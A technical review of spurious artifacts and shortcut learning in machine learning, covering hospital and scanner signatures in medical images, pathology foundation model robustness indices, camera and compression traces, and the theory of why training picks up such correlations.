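# Spurious artifacts in training data and methods for learning representations that ignore them

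## What spurious artifacts are and why models learn them

A spurious artifact is a trace of how data was collected, processed or labelled that happens to correlate with the answer a model has to predict. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93.1% of the time on new scans from those two systems, but only 81.5% of the time on scans from a third. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the scans. Since 34.2% of scans at one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the other, the hospital alone was a good predictor of the diagnosis.

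People encountered this kind of failure long before neural networks. In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) retells this story and lists similar cases from speech recognition to trading. Computer vision researchers knew a related problem as dataset bias. For example, photographs of cows mostly show grass, so grass predicts "cow". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these problems under the name "shortcut learning" and added a toy example in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the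 other two corners, so the network learned to classify the shapes by their position. It did well on new images with the same layout but could only guess once the shapes moved. The usual test set, a random sample of the same data, therefore did not reveal the problem.

### The terms

Researchers since then have used "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans" more or less interchangeably, a problem that motivated the survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. The definitions below distinguish these ideas.

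| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | A property of the input that bears on the task and should still predict the label where people use the model | Clouding of the lung |
| Nuisance feature | A property of the input that the prediction should not depend on | The scanner that made the image |
| Artifact | A nuisance feature that collection, processing or labelling left in the data | A metal token on the scan |
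| Signature | An artifact that identifies its source | A token that only one hospital uses |
| Spurious correlation | A link between a nuisance feature and the label that holds in training and may not hold elsewhere | Hospital A's scans show more pneumonia |
| Shortcut | A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation | "Hospital A, so pneumonia" |
| Representation | The vector of numbers into which a model turns an input before predicting | A network's last hidden layer |
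| Environment, or domain | The part of the data that comes from one set of conditions | All scans from hospital A |
| Group | The examples that share one label and one value of the nuisance feature | Healthy patients at hospital A |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the group where the model does worst | 0%, if the model calls every scan from A pneumonia |
| Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) | Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data | Fitting a classifier to all the scans pooled |
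| Probe | A simple classifier that someone trains on a frozen representation to see what information it holds | Guessing the hospital from the last hidden layer |
| Foundation model | A large model, trained on broad data, whose representations serve many tasks | An image network reused for X-rays |
| Reward model | A model that learns from comparisons between answers to score how good an answer is | A scorer of chatbot replies |

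Which features count as core depends on the task and cannot be determined from the data. In a standard benchmark of landbirds and waterbirds, the background is a nuisance if the task is to classify the bird, but Steinmann and colleagues point out that the bird would be the nuisance if the task were to classify the habitat. They also object to the definition in another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which requires the spurious attribute to be non-predictive, because a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious.

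A more formal version comes from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Split the input $z$ into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and require

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

In training, the spurious part carries information about the label $y$ that the core lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This description leaves out tasks where the core feature already determines the label. In those tasks, the spurious part adds no information even in training, yet models still rely on it.

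### Three kinds of invariance

Much of the work on remedies tries to make a model "invariant" to a nuisance feature $Z$, which can mean any of three different requirements. In one example, 34% of patients at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 1% at hospital B.

Marginal invariance means that the representation $\phi(X)$ has the same distribution for every value of the nuisance feature, $\phi(X) \perp Z$. A model with this property flags the same share of patients at both hospitals. A perfect detector would flag 34% of patients at one hospital and 1% at the other, so it does not satisfy marginal invariance.

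Conditional invariance requires the same distribution only among examples with the same label, $\phi(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Sick patients at A must get the same distribution of scores as sick patients at B, and likewise for healthy patients. The perfect detector satisfies this condition.

Counterfactual invariance applies to individual inputs. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write $X(z)$ for the input we would have seen if the nuisance feature had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all $z, z'$. For example, its prediction for a patient would be the same if the scan had been taken at a different hospital.

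The distributional conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Suppose a model reads a scanner bit and an unrelated random bit, and outputs 1 when they differ. Its output is a fair coin flip on either scanner and for either label, so marginal and conditional invariance both hold, yet changing the scanner flips every prediction. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses essentially this construction and proves that no set of independences bounds how often a binary prediction stays the same when $Z$ changes. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap but found in text experiments that enforcing the right independence brought models close to counterfactual invariance. The two results are compatible because trained networks need not resemble the worst case, but passing an independence test is weak evidence of counterfactual invariance on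 its own.

### Why ordinary training picks up artifacts

Take a balanced label, $+1$ or $-1$. A core feature agrees with it 90% of the time and an artifact 95% of the time, independently given the label. Under that independence, logistic regression with unlimited data gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds, a standard fact that Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves for several artifacts at once:

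$$w_{\text{core}} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20, \qquad w_{\text{artifact}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94.$$

The model adds the two signed weights and predicts the sign of the sum. When the features agree, both lead to the same prediction. When they conflict, the prediction always follows the artifact, because the artifact's weight (2.94) is larger than the core feature's (2.20). The core feature affects only the model's confidence, which is 99.4% when the two agree and 68% when they conflict.

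Training rewards reliance on the artifact because the artifact is right more often than the core feature. Out of 1,000 examples, both features are right in 855 and both are wrong in 5. In the 140 where they conflict, the artifact is right in 95 and the core feature in 45. A model that follows the artifact therefore gets 50 more examples right than one that follows the core feature, and nothing in the training data offsets that gain.

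| | Training: artifact agrees 95% | Artifact uninformative: 50% | Artifact reversed: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with both features | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Core-only model | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The problem can be seen in worst-group accuracy even when the data distribution stays the same. On training examples where the artifact disagrees with the label, the model with both features scores 0%, while the core-only model still scores 90%. The optimiser is working correctly, because the shortcut is the best available rule for the training distribution, and a model that avoids it is five points less accurate on data from that distribution.

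### Shortcuts when the core feature is perfect

That explanation does not cover cases where the core feature predicts the label without error. Hair colour in a photograph determines the label "blond", so an ideal classifier needs no other feature, but trained networks still rely on correlated ones. There are two main explanations for this.

One reason models learn spurious artifacts is that they favor simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. They built 50-dimensional data in which every coordinate predicts the label perfectly. One coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, while each of the other 49 arranges them in five alternating slabs and needs four cuts. They then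 tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling their values across examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others left the network's outputs essentially unchanged. Similarly, networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Networks relied on the simple feature even when noise made it less predictive than the complex ones. These datasets are constructed, and the paper describes the extension to natural data as a conjecture.

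In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network trained on data whose label depends on whether two input bits differ, while a third bit agrees with the label most of the time. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches, learns the third bit first and exponentially fast, and this then suppresses learning of the real rule. As the dimension $d$ grows, accuracy on examples where the third bit disagrees with the label falls to zero, even with enough data to learn the rule if the third bit were absent. The proof requires the share of these exceptions to vanish faster than $1/\log d$. Preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that with a fixed share, the network eventually learns the rule but does not forget the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided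 Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also derives, in a different simplified model, that the network learns the shortcut first.

However, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts while small-batch SGD favours core features. This result is about which solution is stable under training noise, and it assumes that the network already contains separate subnetworks for separate features, so it may be compatible with models learning the shortcut first. The claim that models learn artifacts early is better supported than the claim that they never learn core features.

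The other account does not assume that the artifact is simpler. The margin of an example is $y\,w^\top x$, its label times the model's score. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual logistic loss gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose weights have the smallest norm $\|w\|$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The model therefore favors features that can separate the classes with small weights.

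In the simplest case, this argument predicts no shortcut, as noted in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). Suppose the core feature equals the label, and the artifact is $\pm 1$ and usually, but not always, matches the label. The typical examples require $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{artifact}} \ge 1$, and the exceptions require $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{artifact}} \ge 1$. The smallest-norm solution is $(1, 0)$, however rare the exceptions are.

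Real data differ because the core feature is not one tidy number. On digit and object images, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the norm needed to separate the classes by core features grows with the number of examples (they take this as given and do not explain it). It then becomes cheaper to let the artifact handle the majority and spend a little norm on the few exceptions. If $r$ is the norm needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the norm needed to fit everything, the weight on the artifact satisfies

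$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{artifact}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

At $r = 0.01$ that weight is at least 0.8. As $r$ approaches 1 it has to vanish.

They also found that a model can rely on the artifact because training stops before that reliance has faded. Even in the plain case, the first gradient steps push the model towards the artifact in proportion to the correlation, and the remaining reliance fades only like $1/\ln t$ in training time $t$, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. To isolate this effect in neural networks, they duplicated the majority examples until there were ten for every exception. This doesn't change the geometry of the data, but the networks relied more on the artifact.

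*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly an artifact can mislead a linear model with fewer parameters than examples. One of the model's 300 inputs equals the label, another is an artifact that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger, and the rest are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored below 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data where the artifact matched the label only 10% of the time. Because the artifact is large, the model can use it with only a small weight. It then fits the training examples where the artifact and label disagree by memorising their noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples of that kind. The theorem behind the simulation requires a large enough artifact, so a feature's scale matters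 as well as its correlation with the label.

In this linear setting, a model gives every example the same margin if and only if it uses only the perfect core feature. The proposed remedy is therefore to train with losses that start rising again once a margin passes a threshold, which pushes the model toward uniform margins. These losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks without artifact labels in training. The guarantee does not extend to the 90%/95% example, where the artifact adds information.

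### Random noise and systematic error

Whether more data helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose annotators accidentally flip each label with probability $\delta$ below one half. If an input is truly positive with probability $q$, its recorded label is positive with probability $\delta + (1-2\delta)q$, which exceeds one half exactly when $q$ does. The flips therefore don't change the best prediction for each input, and a larger sample allows those predictions to be estimated more accurately.

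Random errors in the core feature are more harmful because they make the model rely relatively more on the artifact. Alavi shows that if errors invert the core feature in a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, its agreement with the label drops from $p$ to $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, agreement drops to 82% and the core feature's weight falls from 2.20 to 1.52, while the artifact's weight stays at 2.94.

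Error tied to a source does not average out with more data. Ten times as many scans from the same two hospitals would only make the estimates of their pneumonia rates, 34.2% and 1.2%, more exact. Zech and colleagues tested this by drawing cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on the third hospital as on the first two. When they differed about tenfold, the model scored higher on new scans from the first two hospitals but not on scans from the third.

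On their natural, unbalanced data, the pooled model scored 93.1%, largely by telling the hospitals apart. Within each hospital it scored only 80.5% and 73.3%, while ranking patients by hospital alone gave 86.1%. At the third hospital, the pooled model scored 81.5%, compared with 75.6% and 72.5% for the models trained on a single hospital. That site had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the comparison is loose, but pooling seems to have produced a somewhat better model along with a badly inflated score.

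Even a very large dataset does not by itself prevent models from learning spurious artifacts, as Geirhos and colleagues also point out. In an extreme example, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models on a large collection of knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate.

### How an artifact comes to go with a label

Sometimes the label affects how people collect the data. Pathak and colleagues report that skin-cancer classifiers have relied on rulers in the picture, plausibly because clinicians are more likely to measure a lesion they already suspect is cancerous.

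A common cause can also link a nuisance feature to the label. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review gets, where the nuisance feature is the review's sentiment. If books attract both happier reviews and more generous voters, sentiment correlates with helpfulness even though neither causes the other. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives a similar example, where "pizza" appears in positive reviews and "sushi" in negative ones. Swapping the words would not change the opinion a review expresses, and the pattern could easily reverse with a different set of reviewers.

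The way examples are selected for a dataset can create a spurious correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, then genre predicts rating in the dataset even if it does not among films in general.

The route by which an artifact becomes associated with the label determines which kind of invariance to enforce. If the label produces the artifact in the 90%/95% example, a core-only model predicts $+1$ for 86% of inputs whose artifact reads $+1$ and for 14% of the rest, because the labels differ between the two groups. A marginal invariance penalty would therefore penalize the desired model, while a conditional invariance penalty would not. The book reviews call for the marginal penalty instead. Among reviews with many votes, those with thin content tend to owe their votes to generous book readers, and so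 tend to be cheerful. A good content-based predictor therefore varies with sentiment once the votes are fixed. For selection, Veitch and colleagues again derive the conditional penalty, provided that the association is purely spurious.

How much better sampling helps also depends on where a correlation comes from. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that the sampling introduced, such as a photographer's tag on only the waterbird pictures, from those that already exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water. More careful collection removes the tag, but the pictures will still show waterbirds near water.

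Inputs and labels alone cannot show how an artifact entered the training data. Two causal explanations can fit the same training distribution perfectly but differ on which feature is stable. Alavi cites this result as the reason that finding shortcuts without side information is impossible in general. Someone has to know or find out where each example came from and what rule was used to select it for the dataset.

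## Finding signatures of equipment, sites and image processing

Researchers cannot check whether scanner type correlates with diagnosis unless the dataset records which scanner made each image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York from those taken in its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test scans correctly. They discovered why only after inspecting the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model trained and tested only at this hospital could use these scanner differences to help predict pneumonia.

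### What to record

A useful record includes the individual machine and its model, the site and department, the acquisition protocol, the version of the software that produced the image, any compression or resizing, and the date. The date matters even with a single machine, because sensors wear out and repairs and software updates can change the images, as Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. If a study scans all its patients in spring and its healthy volunteers in autumn, any such change between the two periods will correlate with the diagnosis.

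The record should also include the rule that produced the label. At Mount Sinai, software extracted labels from radiologists' reports and marked pneumonia as present if a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. Zech and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the hospital's 34.2% pneumonia rate. A model that recognises Mount Sinai's images may therefore be partly learning where the labelling standard is looser.

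### Measuring whether the source goes with the label

With two sources and two labels, the phi coefficient measures the association:

$$\varphi = \frac{N_{1,\text{sick}}\,N_{2,\text{healthy}} - N_{2,\text{sick}}\,N_{1,\text{healthy}}}{\sqrt{N_1\,N_2\,N_{\text{sick}}\,N_{\text{healthy}}}}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of people scanned on device 1, $N_{1,\text{sick}}$ is the number of those who are sick, and so on. A value of 0 means no association, and a value of $+1$ or $-1$ means the device determines the label. The counts for Zech and colleagues' two large hospitals give about 0.49.

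Cramér's V extends the idea to any number of sources and labels:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(\min(r,c)-1)}}$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of sources and labels, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\chi^2$ is the usual chi-squared statistic, which adds up how far each cell of the table is from the count that independence would predict. For a two-by-two table, $V$ equals the absolute value of $\varphi$.

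Phi can look small even when the link between label and source is strong. If 5% of patients are sick and two hospitals each supply half the data, $\varphi$ reaches only 0.23 even when every sick patient comes from the same hospital, so it helps to list the label's rate at each source next to the coefficient.

Cramér's V has the opposite problem when there are many categories, because chance alone pushes it above zero. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the association between an image's class and its JPEG compression settings in two versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. $V$ was 0.047 for the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the one with about 21,000. If class and compression were unrelated, $V^2$ would average roughly $(\max(r,c)-1)/n$, where $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of classes and compression settings and $n$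 is the number of images. That gives a $V$ of about 0.03 for the smaller version and 0.04 for the larger. The real association is therefore weaker than the raw values imply, although it is still stronger in the larger version. Shuffling the source labels many times and recomputing $V$ each time gives the chance level for any dataset.

### Hospitals, and how to read an AUROC

Besides the association, it matters how easily a model can recognise the source from the input. Researchers usually report this as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a model catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

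$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The 93.1% that Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia model scored was an AUROC of 0.931.

This definition also explains why ranking patients by hospital alone did so well. Zech and colleagues had 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana, which they kept for external testing. Of the scans from the first two, Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of those with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without. A "model" that gives every Mount Sinai scan a high score and every NIH scan a low one therefore gets

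$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.915 - 0.201) = 0.857,$$

close to the measured 0.861.

Such comparisons between hospitals do not help a doctor tell which patients at one hospital have pneumonia. With the threshold set to detect 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the pooled model correctly ruled out pneumonia in 70.6% of patients without it in the combined data, but in only 45.1% at Mount Sinai and 23.4% at the NIH.

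The engineered cohorts, in which 5% of patients always had pneumonia but the split between the hospitals varied, show how little association is enough:

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | Size of $\varphi$ | AUROC, new scans from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.18 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.18 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
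| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.22 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The rise in the third column is well established. The fall in the last column is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a scan came from. Heat maps showed that it picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that image processing or compression could leave such traces across the whole picture.

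### Four machines of the same model

Hospitals differ in their patients and habits as well as their machines. Bender and colleagues looked at the machines more directly by comparing four units of one model, the MSOT Acuity Echo. It does photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound and 256 sensors record it, so that doctors can map blood and oxygen. The team tested three of the units in a water tank and used two of them, devices 1 and 2, on people's calves. They traced the differences to particular parts and then tried to correct them:

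| Physical cause | Trace in the data | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Every eighth sensor in device 2 responds slightly early | Streaks | Shift the signal to line up with neighbouring sensors |
| Electrical interference, visible in device 1 | Rings | Subtract the repeating pattern from the 64 outermost sensors |
| Thermal noise in the sensors | A noise level that varies by unit | Average eight successive frames |
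| Four broken sensors in device 1 | Streaks | Fill in the signal from working neighbours |
| Different amounts of coupling fluid in the probe | Skin at different depths | Move the skin to a standard depth |
| Laser energy that varies by unit and wavelength | Different signal strengths | Standard energy correction, before the five steps above |
| Differences in the probe's membrane | A stronger or weaker membrane signal | None |

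Subtracting the interference pattern from all 256 sensors also weakened the signal from the tissue, so the team subtracted it only from the outer sensors.

To measure what remained, they used the normalised Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). In its linear form it compares a centred matrix of image features $X_c$ with the centred device labels $Z_c$:

$$\text{nHSIC} = \frac{\lVert Z_c^\top X_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c \rVert_F\,\lVert Z_c^\top Z_c \rVert_F}.$$

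$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the result lies between 0 and 1. After the corrections, dependence on the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189, which was still higher than dependence on health. Dependence on health barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043, so the corrections probably removed little of the disease signal.

A network could still identify the device from the corrected images with an AUROC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, it reached 0.98 with all the wavelengths and 0.74 with only one.

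The two results are compatible because nHSIC reflects how much of the total variation is associated with the device, whereas a classifier can identify the device from one reliable difference, however small. Suppose one feature is $+a$ on the first device and $-a$ on the second, and an unrelated feature has variance 1. Then nHSIC is $a^2/\sqrt{a^4+1}$. Shrinking $a$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces nHSIC from 0.71 to 0.01, but a classifier that uses the first feature still has an AUROC of 1.0. Images that look alike, or clusters that merge in a plot, are therefore poor evidence that a signature has been removed.

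### When a device signature becomes a shortcut

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They drew training sets of 96 people from a pool of 295. In each set, half the people were sick and half came from each of the two devices. They varied $\varphi$, the correlation between disease and device, from $-1$ to $1$ in steps of 0.25. At $\varphi = 0.5$, 36 sick and 12 healthy people came from one device, and 12 sick and 36 healthy people came from the other. The test set had 64 people, 16 for each combination of device and health status.

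Networks trained at $\varphi = 0$ did about equally well whatever the correlation in the test data. Those trained at $-0.5$ did well only when the test data had a correlation at least as strong in the same direction, and got steadily worse as that correlation weakened or reversed. They tended to classify people on one device as sick and people on the other as healthy. Some bias was already visible at a strength of 0.25, and at full correlation the predictions depended entirely on the device.

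The formulas in the paper make it possible to predict this decline from a single balanced test. Let $\Delta_{\text{TPR}}$ be the share of sick people whom the model catches on device 1 minus the share on device 2, and let $\Delta_{\text{TNR}}$ be the same difference for healthy people whom it clears. If half of the people are sick and half were scanned on each device, balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares, is a straight line in the correlation of the test data:

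$$\text{BA}(\varphi) = \text{BA}(0) + \frac{\varphi}{4}\left(\Delta_{\text{TPR}} - \Delta_{\text{TNR}}\right).$$

The line is flat for a model that treats both devices alike. A model that classifies everyone on device 1 as sick and everyone on device 2 as healthy scores 100% at $\varphi = 1$, 50% at $\varphi = 0$ and 0% at $\varphi = -1$.

The network trained at $\varphi = 0$ still encoded device information in its early and middle layers, but this had little effect on its predictions. A detectable signature therefore does harm mainly when it also helps predict the label. Balancing the data stops the signature from being useful for that prediction, but the device information remains in the representation if someone later reuses it for another task.

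It is less clear how far these thresholds generalise. Recognising the device was trivial here, whereas detecting the disease was hard (an AUROC of about 0.77), so training favoured the shortcut unusually strongly. The two devices were also different versions of the same device model, one from before its European safety certification and one from after, so part of the signature may belong to the version rather than the individual machine. A second network architecture gave similar results.

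### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

A foundation model can carry a signature into every task built on it. Pathology foundation models learn from very large numbers of tissue images, and each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined whether such models place an image closer to others of the same cancer or to others from the same hospital. They took 2,000 small tissue patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in a model's representation.

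Each neighbour falls into one of four types:

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Same biology** | SS | SO |
| **Other biology** | OS | OO |

Their robustness index is the number of neighbours with the same biology divided by the number from the same centre. PathoROB, a benchmark that Jonah Kömen and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, uses the same name for a different quantity that ignores the SS neighbours:

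$$R_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{SS + SO}{SS + OS}, \qquad R_{\text{share}} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}.$$

Suppose 50 neighbours divide into 40 SS, 2 SO, 6 OS and 2 OO. The ratio is $42/46 \approx 0.91$, which looks almost balanced, while the share is $2/8 = 0.25$. For the same set of neighbours, the two versions agree on which side is larger, because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the share exceeds 0.5. But a score of 0.9 is slightly bad as a ratio and very good as a share.

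On the ratio scale, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.20. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. PathoROB then tested 20 models on around 100,000 patches from 34 centres. BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes behind it, reports that a simple classifier could identify a patch's hospital with 88–98% accuracy and that every model had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites scores of 0.463 to 0.877 on the share scale from an earlier version of the PathoROB study.

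Classification errors also show the hospital's influence. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote of its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had led to a wrong answer. With five centres, a fifth of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, the nearest one came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. Logistic regression can in principle ignore the parts of a representation that encode the hospital, but it also tended to fail on the patches that neighbour voting got wrong for this reason. In one PathoROB example, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

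#### Does scale help?

More training data seems to make models more robust, but the evidence does not isolate its effect. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between a model's robustness and the size of its training data in the PathoROB study. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse data and models that combine images with text reports did best. But these models differ in many other ways, and comparisons between individual models are mixed. Virchow2 was trained on about twice as many slides as Virchow and was more robust, while Phikon-v2 was trained on over ten times as many image tiles as Phikon and was less robust on de Jong and colleagues' test (0.74 against 0.84).

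*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) overstates the problem for the best current models when it summarises earlier work as showing that models encode the centre and scanner more prominently than biology, regardless of the scale of their training data. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) computed the share version for 20 pathology models on Camelyon, a dataset of tumour and normal tissue. Nine scored above 0.5, and scores ranged from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the pathology models, though it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

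#### What the index misses

The index has a weakness of its own. It counts only SO and OS neighbours, and with the 11 nearest neighbours that the standard procedure selected for Camelyon, most patches had neither. Between 10% and 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different patches. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that gives every patch a score:

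$$m_i = \frac{d_i^{OS} - d_i^{SO}}{d_i^{OS} + d_i^{SO}},$$

where $d_i^{OS}$ and $d_i^{SO}$ are the average distances from patch $i$ to its five nearest neighbours of each type. A positive value means that biology outweighs the centre. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the new measure revealed failures that an average hides. Even for Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or below.

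These measures predict shortcuts. When Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between centre and diagnosis, models with higher margins lost less accuracy (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets). The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, for centres outside the training data.

A model's accuracy at identifying the source is a less dependable guide. On Camelyon, ranking the models by this accuracy gave almost exactly the reverse of the robustness index's ranking. But Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides from a single hospital and found that HistoEncoder was best both at identifying the slide (90.3%) and at grading cancer on unseen slides (59.7%). That test is small and hard, and always answering with the most common grade would score about 46%. Each slide also came from a different patient, so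 some of what identifies a slide may be real biological differences between patients.

Controlled tests are somewhat more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* examined soft-tissue tumours under different stains and scanners, and several foundation models held up fairly well, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains. Batch correction, which adjusts representations to remove differences between centres, reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a higher robustness index for every model it fine-tuned.

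### Cameras and image compression

Ordinary photographs carry signatures too, most of them invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 image models by training linear probes on their representations to predict how an image had been processed (JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the method of resizing) or how a camera had taken it (make, model, exposure, aperture, light sensitivity and focal length). The traces were strongest in models such as CLIP that learn to match images with captions. Probes on some of these models predicted compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy.

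Camera settings are harder to test because they correlate with the subject of the photograph. A probe might appear to detect a long lens when it is only detecting a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore blanked out the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little to identify the subject, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training or the test data. When the probes predicted which of nine manufacturers made the camera, chance accuracy was 11%, but they exceeded 20% for every caption-trained model and 30% for some.

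To see whether these traces interfere with recognition, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a modern smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one picture, a model had to find the other picture of the same subject among a set of images. A model with almost perfect accuracy could drop below 85% when the incorrect images came from the same type of camera as the given picture, so the similarity between images depended partly on the camera. Since the smartphones were all at least four years newer than the cameras, the test cannot separate the effect of device type from that of age.

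### Where camera and compression signatures come from

Stojnić and colleagues argue that models learn these traces because they help predict the content. For example, in a large web collection of captioned images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test this explanation, they assigned each of 1,000 ImageNet classes one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressed the training images. Each image got its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise, so Cramér's V between class and setting was roughly equal to $p$. They trained a network at several values of $p$ from 0 to 100%.

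At $p = 0$, a probe could predict the JPEG setting only slightly better than chance. As $p$ increased, the probe became more accurate and compression had a greater effect on the network's ability to recognise objects. The network's accuracy on the original test images fell noticeably once the correlation was strong, but it rose on test images with the same artificial correlation. A test set compressed in the same way as the training data would therefore have made the worse model look better.

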